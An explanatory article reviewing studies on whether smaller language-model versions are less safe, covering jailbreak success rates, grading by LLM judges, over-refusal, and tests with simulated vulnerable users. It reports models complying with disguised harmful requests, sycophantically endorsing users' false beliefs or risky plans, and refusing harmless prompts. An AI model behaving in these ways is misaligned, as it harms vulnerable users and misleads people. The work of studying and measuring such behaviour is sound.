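# Are smaller language models less safe than larger ones, and what does that mean for switching to a cheaper model?

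## What a smaller model version is and how its safety is tested

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and so do many customer-service assistants sold under other companies' names. Developers usually sell a model in several versions. The flagship is the largest and most expensive. The smaller versions are cheaper and faster, and often have labels such as mini, nano, lite, flash or haiku. Organisations often choose a smaller version for products that the public uses, so it matters whether smaller versions behave less safely.

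Suppose a phone company moves its support chatbot from GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship in March 2026, to GPT-5.4 mini to save money. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Mistral AI release new hardware-efficient language models* (2026), the mini version came within 5% of the flagship on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), one for programming and one for operating a computer. A week after the switch, a customer tells the chatbot that they've lost their job and aren't sleeping. Later in the chat, they ask it to close their line on Friday and move the leftover credit to their sister, because they won't need it after that. The request is routine and breaks no rule. A careful clerk would still stop and ask if the customer was all right, and the two benchmarks don't show whether the mini version would do the same.

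### How developers make a smaller version

A language model's size is its number of parameters, usually given in billions (B). Parameters are the numbers the model uses to calculate its replies. Training adjusts them, using enormous amounts of text, to improve the model's predictions, and afterward they stay fixed. A model with more parameters generally needs more memory and more computation per word, which makes it more expensive to use.

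There is no agreed size limit for a small model. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) set theirs at 4B parameters in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, but the mini version of a commercial flagship may well be far larger. The parameter count can also be misleading. Mixtral-8x7B has 47B parameters but uses only about 13B to process each word or part of a word, as Pal (2026) points out in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*.

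The simplest way to make a small model is to train a small network from scratch. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives OLMo-2-1B and TinyLlama-1.1B as examples. Developers who already have a large model can use a cheaper method, distillation, which trains the small model to imitate the large one's outputs. Distillation can show the small model the probability that the large model gave to every possible next word. This provides much more information per sentence than ordinary training, which shows only the word that actually came next.

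Distillation is often combined with pruning, which means cutting parts out of the large model. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the French developer Mistral did this. Mistral started with a 24B model and ranked each layer (one stage of the calculation) by how large its output was relative to its input. It removed the lowest-ranked layers and narrowed the rest until 14B parameters remained, then trained the smaller model on the parent's predictions. It pruned the result to 8B and repeated the training, then did the same to reach 3B. The whole process used between 1 and 3 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Qwen3. Meta also used pruning and distillation to make its Llama-3.2 1B and 3B models. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a Korean-English model whose developers added an "assistant teacher",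 about half the parent's size, to bridge the gap between the parent and the smaller model.

This process produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant. Mistral then post-trained each size separately, using example answers and rankings of better and worse replies. Post-training is also when developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests, a step that *EASE* calls refusal training. A developer therefore has to teach and check a 3B model's behavior again, even after doing so for the 24B one.

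Quantisation instead keeps every parameter but stores each one with fewer bits, which introduces some rounding. A 7B model takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Customers usually cannot see whether a provider has quantised a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grades developers on whether they disclose 100 items, including the quantisation of the model they serve and the models it derives from. The average grade fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the list of items and the set of companies also changed.

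Size is also often secret, because developers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, do not publish parameter counts. Outsiders' estimates are poor. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reasoned that a model must store any fact it cannot work out, so the number of obscure facts it recalls sets a minimum for its size. By Li's own account, the estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis in a blog post, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. After they corrected a scoring inconsistency and removed ambiguous questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 dropped from about 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. They took the drop as a sign of a problem with the method and did not offer the lower figure as the true size.

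That leaves price and label as rough indicators of a model's size. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported a price cut of roughly 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version in its line, but a price cut does not make a model smaller. The Decoder's *OpenAI ships GPT-5.4 mini and nano* reported that the input price of GPT-5.4 mini was three times that of GPT-5 mini, though both are labelled "mini". Calling a closed model a smaller version therefore mostly describes its place in its developer's product line.

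### Three kinds of safety test

Safety behaviour is how a model acts when its reply could cause harm. Depending on the case, the right response may be to refuse, correct the user, warn them or refer them to help. Safety tests differ in where the danger appears.

The oldest kind of safety test uses requests that are themselves harmful. For example, a user asks for a text message that will trick pensioners into giving up their bank codes. A reply is safe if it declines, perhaps explaining how to recognise such messages, and unsafe if it supplies one. Testers also disguise the request, for instance by saying that a character in a novel has to send the message and that the wording must be realistic. A prompt written to get a model to comply with something it would normally refuse is called a jailbreak. Pal gave twelve models 400 plain harmful prompts each, then the same requests wrapped in published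 jailbreak templates. Every model did worse on the wrapped requests, so a test that uses only plain ones will make any model look safer than it is. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which did best of the twelve on the wrapped requests, complied with 1.8% of the plain ones and 9.4% of the wrapped ones.

In a validation-seeking test, the user presents a false belief or a harmful plan and looks for approval. For example, a user might write that their doctor is using heart tablets to control them, that they stopped taking the tablets on Monday, and that they finally feel free, then ask, "Wasn't that the right call?" A safe reply disagrees kindly, warns that stopping suddenly can be dangerous, and urges them to ring a doctor or pharmacist today. An unsafe reply congratulates them on trusting their instincts. The unsafe reply is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense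 of the truth or the user's interests.

One message rarely shows how far a model will go along with a user, so researchers simulate whole conversations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play the user. The researchers created 30 characters by combining five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, with six things the user might want from the chatbot, such as validation of a belief or help with a risky action. Each character had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, which a single-question test would have missed.

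The phone company example is a harmful-context test, in which the request looks ordinary but is dangerous because of what the user has said or who the user is. A safe reply would ask directly whether the customer is thinking about suicide and offer a crisis line before touching the account. An unsafe reply would just confirm that the line closes on Friday. A flat refusal to discuss the matter would also be unsafe, because the customer would get no help.

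*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built such tests around simulated teenagers, using 106 scenarios written by clinicians. The teenager states the problem outright in some versions and only hints at it in others. Together, the 18 chatbots tested failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where those signs came up. Telling the chatbots that the user was a teenager and that safety came first reduced many other failures but left this figure at 52%. Mock and colleagues argue that a refusal score cannot show whether a model recognises a risk that emerges over a conversation, and their result supports this.

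These kinds sometimes overlap. For example, a simulated user in a manic state who wants approval for a reckless purchase is both seeking validation and in a condition that changes what a safe answer would be.

### From replies to scores

For harmful requests the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts with which a model complies. Lower is better. Its natural companion is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Neither number catches everything. Take three imaginary models, each given 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones:

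| Model | Complies with harmful prompts | Refuses them | Replies incoherently | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 90 | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Muddled | 8 | 32 | 60 | 8% | 2% |

The model that refuses everything has the lowest attack success rate, but it is useless, as its over-refusal rate shows. The muddled model's problem is harder to detect because it scores better than the careful model on both percentages. However, it produced only 40 coherent replies to harmful prompts, and 8 of those, or one in five, complied. Making it more fluent without making it more cautious might produce a more dangerous model.

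Some benchmarks score a harmful reply 0, an ambiguous one 0.5 and a safe one 1. On that scale, the muddled model scores 0.62 and the careful model 0.90. The muddled model's score rises to 0.92, just ahead of the careful model's, if ambiguous replies count as safe, and drops to 0.32 if they count as harmful.

Shaik and colleagues found that 55% of replies from 16 small models on the benchmark HarmBench were labelled ambiguous, compared with 6% on a set of short, blatantly unsafe prompts. The models' ranking on HarmBench changed a good deal depending on how those ambiguous replies were treated. A model that is often incoherent can still comply with harmful requests. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model Pal tested, gave muddled replies to 31.1% of the disguised requests but still had an attack success rate of 70.8%.

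Researchers have thousands of replies to grade, so they mostly use an LLM judge, a second language model with written grading instructions, to decide which are harmful. They check the judge against people, and the agreement is decent but not high. In Mock and colleagues' study, the judge matched the clinicians' majority view on 91% of 612 decisions, but most of those were about whether a criterion applied to the conversation at all. On the 58 decisions that graded an actual reply, agreement was 0.66, where 1 is perfect. Weilnhammer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between their judge and individual clinicians. The correlation between two clinicians was 0.41, so the judge was about as good as a clinician on a question where clinicians often disagree.

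The judge's errors are a bigger problem when comparing models of different sizes. Pal had a person re-check a tenth of the replies, and the judge agreed with that person least on the models with the highest attack success rates, which were mostly the small ones. When a small model is compared with a large one, the small model's result therefore contains more error. Pal tried the harshest correction, subtracting every muddled reply from the success count. The broad gap between small and large models remained, but some of the rankings among small models changed.

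### Three questions about size

"Are smaller models less safe?" can mean several things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for another.

The phone company needs to compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4 mini, which belong to the same family and generation, so that the developer and period stay fixed. Clean comparisons like this are rarer than they seem. Pal's Llama series takes its 1B and 3B models from version 3.2 and its 70B model from version 3.1. The models under 8B also ran in 4-bit form on a free cloud machine, while the large ones ran on commercial services with different settings. Size probably explains much of those results, but these other differences could also have affected them.

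Comparisons across model families reflect more than size, since developers differ in their training data and in how much effort they put into safety. Microsoft's 3.8B Phi-3.5-mini complied with 25.4% of Pal's disguised requests, and the 47B Mixtral with 41.0%. Among the 26 small models from 14 families that Shaik and colleagues tested, parameter count had almost no correlation with the average safety score (0.10). However, none of those models was larger than 4B, and the scores had the weakness described above. Such results can help someone choose between suppliers, but they don't show what the phone company would give up by switching to a smaller OpenAI model.

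A model's age may matter as well as its size. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that newer versions generally behaved less worryingly than older ones from the same developer, with xAI's Grok as the exception. Mixtral was also the oldest model in Pal's set, so its age may explain its poor results as much as its design does. Customers often change age and size together when they switch models. In late 2026, OpenAI's *Models* page recommended GPT-6.1 Sol for a balance of ability and cost and GPT-6 Luna for cheap, high-volume work, so a customer who moves from Sol to Luna changes both version number and tier. A company that replaces an old flagship with a new mini version could end up with a chatbot that is safer than its old one but less safe than the new flagship.

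## Experiments that compare sizes of the same model on harmful requests

Comparing two sizes of model from one family keeps the developer the same and may keep the generation the same too. Researchers were making such comparisons on harmful requests by 2024, and their results disagreed from the start. Mazeika and colleagues, who built the HarmBench benchmark, tested families of open models between 7B and 70B parameters. According to Pal, they found no link between size and resistance to attack within a family, and argued that training data and methods mattered more.

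Two 2025 surveys of small models, also described by Pal, instead found evidence that smaller models are less safe. Zhang and colleagues tested 63 small models. Safety varied widely between families, but within one family a 1.6B model was about four times easier to attack with plain harmful requests than a 12B model. Yi and colleagues found that most small models were less safe than large ones, and that safety was more closely related to size on jailbreaks than on plain requests. Pal's own study covers a much wider range of sizes, from 0.5B to 671B parameters.

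### The Qwen and Llama families

Two model families in the study, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama, have three sizes each. The table gives Pal's attack success rates on 400 plain prompts and on the same 400 requests in disguise. The last column, explained below, shows how many times higher the odds of success were with the disguises.

| Model | Plain | Disguised | Rise in points | Odds multiplied by |
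|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 59.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 42.4 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 10.8 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 49.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 43.2 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 14.0 | 6.0 |

In both families, the rate falls with each step up in size. The largest Qwen model's rate is ten points lower than the smallest's on plain requests and 58 points lower on disguised ones. With 400 prompts, the sampling error is at most about five points either way. Chance in the choice of prompts could therefore explain some of the smaller drops on plain requests, such as the three points between the 0.5B and 7B Qwen models, but not the drops on disguised requests.

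Compliance varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 76% of disguised requests about fraud but only 25% of those about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Ten of the twelve models complied more often with requests about both cybercrime and fraud than with those about weapons or misinformation. Larger models complied less often on every topic but had a similar imbalance. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, complied with 21% of the cybercrime requests and 10% of the weapons ones. A phone company has more reason to worry about fraud than about weapons, so an overall score could make a model look safer than it would be for that company.

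### Why rises of 59 and 10.8 points are closer than they look

The disguises raised the success rate by 59.0 points for the 0.5B Qwen model and by 10.8 points for the 72B one. Most of this difference comes from the models' different success rates without the disguises, so it doesn't mean the disguises worked more than five times as well on the small model.

The 0.5B model's odds of complying were about 18 times as high on disguised requests as on plain ones, while the 72B model's were about 8 times as high. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The 0.5B model complied with 11.8% of plain requests, so its odds were 0.118 ÷ 0.882, or 0.134. On disguised requests, they were 0.708 ÷ 0.292, or 2.42. The 72B model's odds rose from 0.018 ÷ 0.982, or 0.0183, to 0.126 ÷ 0.874, or 0.144.

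Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the success rate. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so multiplying the odds by 18.1 adds 2.90 to the log-odds, and multiplying them by 7.9 adds 2.06. On this scale the small model's rise is 1.4 times the large model's, whereas in percentage points it is 5.5 times as large.

If the disguises had multiplied the 0.5B model's odds by only 7.9, as they did for the 72B model, its odds would have gone from 0.134 to about 1.05, and its success rate from 11.8% to about 51%. So the same multiplication would have raised the success rate by about 39 points for the 0.5B model, compared with 10.8 points for the 72B model.

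Dividing one percentage by the other doesn't solve the problem, because how many times a rate can multiply depends on where it starts. The large model's rate rose 7-fold and the small model's 6-fold, which makes the large model look more affected. But the small model's rate started at 11.8% and could grow at most about 8.5-fold before reaching 100%, while the large model's started at 1.8% and could grow 55-fold.

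Across all twelve models, the disguises added between 1.7 and 2.9 to the log-odds. The six smaller models averaged 2.33 and the six larger ones 2.00, but that difference may come from grading errors. Qwen2.5-72B complied with about 7 of its 400 plain prompts. If the judge wrongly flags one safe reply in a hundred, about four of those seven are mistakes, so the model complied with fewer plain prompts than measured and the disguises raised its log-odds by more. Pal recalculated the averages assuming that error rate and that the judge catches 90% of real compliance. The difference between small and large models fell from 0.33 to 0.03. Nobody measured the judge's error rates on these replies, so this only illustrates how sensitive the difference is to grading errors.

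Disguises seem to multiply every model's odds of failing by a broadly similar amount, and small models seem to fail more often mainly because they are more likely to fail even without a disguise. This matters for testing, because the twelve models rank in almost the same order on plain requests as on disguised ones (a rank correlation of 0.96). It matters less for someone choosing a chatbot, because a model that complies with 70.8% of harmful requests is still much worse than one that complies with 12.6%.

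### How much of the gap comes from size

Pal ran the small models in 4-bit form and the large ones through commercial services, so size was not the only difference between the smallest and largest models in each family. The drop from 51.2% to 12.6% between the 7B and 72B Qwen models therefore coincides with a change of hosting.

The study's cleanest comparisons of size are between two Qwen models and between two Llama models. The 0.5B and 7B Qwen models come from the same release and ran in the same 4-bit format with the same settings, as did the 1B and 3B Llama models. Disguised prompts succeeded 70.8% of the time on the 0.5B Qwen model and 51.2% on the 7B. They succeeded 65.6% of the time on the 1B Llama model and 53.8% on the 3B.

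The comparisons in which the hosting stayed the same are also the most exposed to grading problems. The judge's agreement with a human checker, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B. Once Pal subtracts the muddled replies, the rate is 39.7% for the 0.5B Qwen model and 38.9% for the 7B, which nearly eliminates a 20-point gap. The Llama gap shrinks from 12 points to under 5. The correction probably goes too far, because some muddled replies do contain harmful material, but it shows how much these comparisons depend on the grading. The gap between the 7B and 72B Qwen models remains large after the correction, at 38.9% against 11.2%, but the hosting also changed between those two models.

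Pal did not run one model both ways on the same prompts, which would be the obvious check, but a separate part of the study offers a rough substitute. It tested whether a user's location matters and found no detectable effect. Pal sent disguised prompts to four models through five cities, this time reaching Qwen2.5-7B through a commercial service. That model complied with 45% to 51% of them, close to the 51.2% from the 4-bit copy. The prompts came from only one of the two collections in the main test, and the service may have quantised its copy too. Still, if hosting explained most of the drop to 12.6%, the hosted 7B model should have complied with considerably fewer prompts.

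Phi-3.5-mini is one of two models that don't fit the size trend. Its rate of 25.4% on disguised requests is less than half that of Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size. Pal warns that this lead is the least stable result in the study, because subtracting muddled replies lowers Phi-3.5-mini's rate to 16.2%, about level with the 70B Llama model. But Phi-3.5-mini still does far better than the other five small models, which remain between 36% and 44% after the same subtraction. It was the only local model that always chose the most likely next word instead of sampling among several, which may have helped. A small probe of its internal activity also suggests that disguising a request blurs the distinction between refusing and complying less in Phi-3.5-mini than in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

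Mixtral breaks the trend in the other direction, complying with 41.0% of the harmful requests, more than twice the rate of the 70B Llama model. It uses only part of its network for each token, but that design can't be the only reason for its high rate, because DeepSeek-V3 shares it and complied with 12.0%.

The study also includes one pair of models like those a company might choose between, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and the cheaper Gemini-2.5-Flash. They belong to the same generation, and Pal accessed both through the same service with the same default settings. Flash complied with 2.0% of plain requests and 13.4% of disguised ones, while Pro complied with 1.8% and 9.4%. The four-point difference on disguised requests could be due to chance, since the test used 400 prompts. Even if real, it is much smaller than the gap between a 0.5B model and a 72B one.

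### A tighter control at much smaller sizes

Researchers can avoid most of these confounds by training the models themselves, as Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with base models from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained at several sizes on known mixtures of text. For one mixture, they took three pretraining runs at each of three sizes (150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters). They gave every run the same safety training four times, changing only the order of the examples, which produced twelve models per size. Each model answered each of 3,212 disguised harmful prompts 20 times.

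| Size | Replies that did not refuse | Prompts refused all 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| 150M | 78.4% | 0.0% |
| 300M | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| 1B | 49.1% | 11.6% |

The researchers gave all the models the same safety examples, used the same judge for each, and dropped incoherent replies before calculating the rates. On this evidence, the same examples produced fewer refusals in smaller models.

These rates are too high because the judge often missed refusals when the prompt was a jailbreak. For 1B models trained on this mixture, checking the judge's labels against human labels lowers the rate from about 49% to about 26%. The error could easily be different for 150M models, so the order of the three sizes is more reliable than the gaps between them. A reply that doesn't refuse also isn't always harmful, since a 150M model may go along with a request but have nothing useful to offer.

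The models also differed in pretraining. The 1B models trained on 100 billion tokens. Based on DataDecide's training budgets, the 300M models received about a twelfth as much computation and the 150M models about a fiftieth. Some of that difference is unavoidable because a smaller model needs less computation per token, but the smaller models also trained on less text, roughly 30 billion and 15 billion tokens. Either their size or their more limited pretraining could have made the safety training less effective.

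Commercial small models are trained very differently. Mistral used at least a trillion tokens to distil its 14B, 8B and 3B models from a larger one. The biggest model in this experiment is also only as big as the smallest Llama in Pal's. The result is good evidence that extremely small models are harder to train to refuse, but we can learn little from it about switching from a flagship to a commercial mini version, which may be a hundred times larger than any model tested here.

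Training can change how often a model fails to refuse by a similar amount, even when its size stays fixed. Chang and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a model from the research institute Ai2 whose post-training recipe they had copied. It failed to refuse 24.8% of the time after the first stage of post-training, which uses example answers, 38.7% after the second stage, which uses rankings of better and worse replies, and 42.8% in the final release. That is a rise of 18 points, compared with the 21 points that separate the 300M and 1B models.

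### The luck of the training run

Chang and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what happens if a developer pretrains the same model twice. A pretraining run begins with a seed, a number that fixes the random starting values of the parameters and the order in which the model sees the text. They compared 150 models of 1B parameters, with 25 mixtures of text, three seeds per mixture and two rounds of safety training per seed. For every pair of models, they measured how closely the refusal rates matched prompt by prompt.

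Two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984, after a correction for sampling noise. The correlation fell to 0.811 when only the pretraining seed differed, and to 0.779 when the mixture of text differed as well. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on a second model in 67% of cases if the two shared a pretraining run, and in 27% if they shared only the text.

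It is risky to test a flagship model thoroughly and assume that its smaller version has the same weak spots. In these experiments, models with identical safety training failed on different prompts. The smaller the models were, the less closely their failures matched those of Ai2's 1B model, with a correlation of 0.672 for the 1B models, 0.438 for the 300M models and 0.318 for the 150M models. Part of that decline occurs because a model that fails on most prompts leaves less variation to compare. A distilled and pruned model might inherit more of its parent's weak spots than a model trained from scratch would, but these experiments did not test that.

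Luck also affects how often a model fails, though less than it affects where it fails. A single model's failure rate was typically about 3.4 points away from the average for its mixture of text, so two models that differ only by luck could easily end up five points apart. Pal's 58-point gap in the Qwen family and the 29-point gap between the 150M and 1B models are much too large to come from luck alone. When a comparison uses only one model of each size, a gap of a few points could be luck.

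### Families in which the larger model did worse

The trend is reversed in Google's Gemma-3 family. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) built a test that generates new prompts, so that models can't have seen them in training. They started from documented AI incidents and existing collections of attacks, favoured prompts on which models disagreed, and ended up with 1,768 harmful prompts and 684 harmless ones that merely sound risky. The table shows their results for three families, including gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of downloadable models.

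| Model | Unsafe replies to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 15.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.4% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9% | 16.1% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 2.9% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.6% | 12.7% |

The 27B Gemma model gave more than twice as many unsafe replies as the 1B one. The two were about one point apart on a set of older, fixed tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have missed the difference. The researchers also read some of the replies to a separate set of prompts and noticed that the 27B model would give an ethical warning and then supply the harmful content in full. The 1B model sometimes refused outright, and in one published example it answered only with general advice that left out the harmful detail. Some of its safety may therefore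 come from a lack of ability, which would be little help to a company that needs a capable assistant.

The exact size of the Gemma effect is uncertain. In the paper's comparison of two judges, the 27B model has a safe rate of 13.5%, compared with 85.5% in the main results, and several other models also score lower. Both figures are below the 1B model's 93.8%, so the larger model is less safe either way. The Gemma percentages also imply a different number of prompts from those of the other families (118 about cyber threats, for example, instead of 151), so it is more reliable to compare the Gemma models only with one another. Luck in training could explain part of the eight-point gap in the main results, but it is a less likely explanation for the whole trend because unsafe responses rise across the first three sizes.

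The other two families behaved differently. For Qwen3.5, the unsafe rate barely changed between 4B and 27B. In the gpt-oss family, the smaller model gave more unsafe replies and also refused more harmless requests, which a customer would notice before the unsafe replies.

Results for Meta's Llama models are mixed. Llama-3.3-70B gave unsafe replies to 48.3% of the prompts, the worst result of the 24 models in the main comparison. Deniz and colleagues reported that the rate for the 8B Llama-3 model was about 15% lower, but the 1B and 3B models did not continue the pattern. In Pal's test, the older Llama-3.1-70B was by far the safest of its family. The two tests used different versions of the 70B model and different prompts, and either difference could explain the reversal.

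Other results also contradict the idea that bigger models are safer. Pal cites Wu and colleagues (2026), who found that one automated attack on models distilled from DeepSeek succeeded about 33% of the time at 1.5B parameters and 55% at 32B. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed conclude from more than 24,000 exchanges that design choices seem to matter more than parameter count within the families they tested. However, their work is mainly about whether answers stay faithful to a source document, and they say the pattern needs testing in controlled experiments.

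Pal suggests several reasons why the Qwen and Llama results differ from HarmBench's: fixed templates instead of attacks tuned to each model, much smaller models, a mixture of Llama versions and inconsistent settings. The smaller models can't fully explain the difference, because the steepest part of the Qwen decline lies between 7B and 72B, almost exactly the range in which Mazeika and colleagues found no effect. The type of attack seems a better explanation. A large model that has learned to recognise well-known templates may have no advantage over a smaller one against attacks tuned to each model.

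The evidence that size affects safety is strongest below roughly 1B parameters, where the models' training was most closely matched. Above about 4B, whether a larger model is safer seems to depend on the model family.

### When a muddled reply counts as half safe

Scoring can also create or hide a size trend. Shaik and colleagues, who found almost no link between size and safety across 26 small models, were mainly auditing the benchmarks, using more than 700,000 graded replies. A model that did well on one benchmark could rank much lower on another. On AirBench, a test built from government regulations and company policies, the two smallest versions of GPT-2 scored as safer than the larger ones. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, before developers routinely trained models to refuse, so the smaller versions probably scored better because their replies were too poor to do harm, not because they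 were better at refusing.

The scoring rules can make a larger model appear less safe than a smaller one even when only the larger model has learned to refuse. Most of these benchmarks give half a point for an ambiguous reply, so a model that produced only gibberish would score 0.5. A fluent model that refused 40 of 100 harmful requests and complied with the other 60 would score 0.40. If making the first model larger turned it into the second, its safety score would fall from 0.5 to 0.40.

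On HarmBench, the "ambiguous" label covers any reply that neither complies nor explicitly refuses, so gibberish and a reply that steers the conversation somewhere harmless both get half a point. Shaik and colleagues found more ambiguous verdicts where replies were less fluent, less coherent and less closely related to the prompt. They conclude that the benchmarks don't separate a model's ability from its safety. Multiple-choice tests don't need a judge but have a similar weakness. On a test of social bias, accuracy rose with size in the Qwen2.5 family, while one 1.5B model scored close to zero largely because it kept writing sentences instead of choosing A, B or C.

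The same muddled reply can therefore make a small model look more or less safe, depending on how it is scored. Pal's judge could count it as a successful attack if it contained harmful fragments, which makes small models look worse. A benchmark with three-way scoring gives it half a point, which can make them look better. The main judge in SSP-Bench had only two labels, safe and unsafe, so a vague reply with no harmful content would normally be labelled safe. Larger commercial models give far fewer muddled replies. In Pal's test, such replies made up 1.0% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers to disguised requests and 0.6% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's, too few to change the comparison however the judge counts them.

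## Tests with users who seek validation

A model can learn to recognise and refuse a request for a phishing message, but a user who wants approval often asks for nothing that a rule forbids. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests may still agree with such a user when it shouldn't, so attack success rates don't measure how smaller versions behave with these users.

### How SIM-VAIL builds a conversation

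SIM-VAIL, a test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, uses 30 simulated users, each combining one of five vulnerabilities with one of six intents. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment (a fear of abandonment and a need for reassurance). Depending on the intent, the user wants the chatbot to confirm a harmful belief, offer reassurance, become an emotional crutch, play down symptoms, help with something risky, or glorify an extreme state of mind. The model playing the user also has instructions to stay in character while looking for ways to make the chatbot fail. The scores therefore show how a chatbot responds to a persistent tester, and an ordinary customer would probably cause fewer failures.

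A simulated user in a manic state might want permission to take a risk. They first write that they have slept three hours a night this week and have never thought so clearly. The chatbot congratulates them on their energy, which would be harmless with most people. Two messages later, they say they have found a shop to rent with their savings and ask for help with a resignation letter. If the chatbot writes a good letter, its earlier praise becomes encouragement for the plan. Weilnhammer and colleagues call this a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which replies that would support most users strengthen the thinking that puts this one at risk.

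An LLM judge scores each reply from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions. Two of them cover overall concern and therapeutic quality. Others cover specific risks, such as mishandling self-harm, approving a harmful belief, helping to plan a risky action, inviting dependence or glamorizing illness. A conversation ends early if the model playing the user marks the chatbot as having failed. A second judge from another developer scored the same conversations, and the two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.91.

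The chatbots gave the most concerning replies to users with psychosis or mania, and the fewest to users with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Replies were worst when users glorified an extreme state, sought dependence or asked for help with risky actions. The chatbots behaved significantly better with a mentally healthy user who had the same six intents. A company that tests a chatbot only with calm, healthy customers will therefore miss many of the concerning replies.

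Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 for concerning behaviour, where 1 means none, and the next best chatbot, GPT-5, averaged 3.02. Anthropic's own models had played both the user and the judge, so the researchers repeated the Claude test with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9, still lower than any other chatbot's in the original test. The nine chatbots include one pair of flagship and smaller models from the same generation, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both behaved quite differently depending on the type of user, so a single average for either would leave out much of this variation.

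### Giving up a right answer and approving of bad conduct

Researchers use "sycophancy" for two failures that need different tests. In factual sycophancy, a model gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else. For example, a customer insists that a two-year contract signed in March 2025 ends in March 2026, and the chatbot apologises and agrees. In social sycophancy, the model approves of the user's conduct or self-image, often on questions that have no answer key. For example, a user who has been reading their partner's messages writes that anyone would have done the same, and the chatbot replies that they had every right to do it.

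*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses something that called for correction, qualification or resistance. If all agreement counted against a model, one that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

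Larger models usually do better on factual sycophancy. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared models' accuracy when the user offered a correct opinion, an incorrect one or none. Every model did worst when the user was wrong, but larger models kept their correct answers more often. They were not consistently better at noticing their own mistakes without help.

*Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports resistance to sycophancy in five Qwen models, with higher scores meaning more resistance. The score rises from 2.6 at 2B parameters to 6.4 at 4B within the Qwen3.5 generation, and from 13.7 at 7B to 19.3 at 14B within Qwen2.5. But Qwen3-4B scores 13.1, about twice as high as the newer Qwen3.5-4B, so a change of generation at a fixed size moved the score about as much as doubling the size did.

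Greater ability can also make a model more sycophantic. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1 on the same 100 hard maths problems with misleading hints. GPT-5.1 gave in to the hint 8 times and GPT-3.5 never did, although GPT-5.1 solved far more of the problems. The paper's explanation is that a model has to be fairly capable to construct a plausible route to a wrong number. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 gave in 24% to 32% of the time. Testing at only one difficulty level can therefore make the weaker model look either resistant to misleading hints or prone to following them.

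Labels such as "Mini" and "Flash" are a poor guide to how readily models from different developers give way to users. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and measured how often their written reasoning gave way. When users applied pressure with a plain statement, GPT-5.4 Mini did worst, at 78.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 31.5%, though both are smaller versions of their developers' models.

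### Agreement in everyday decisions

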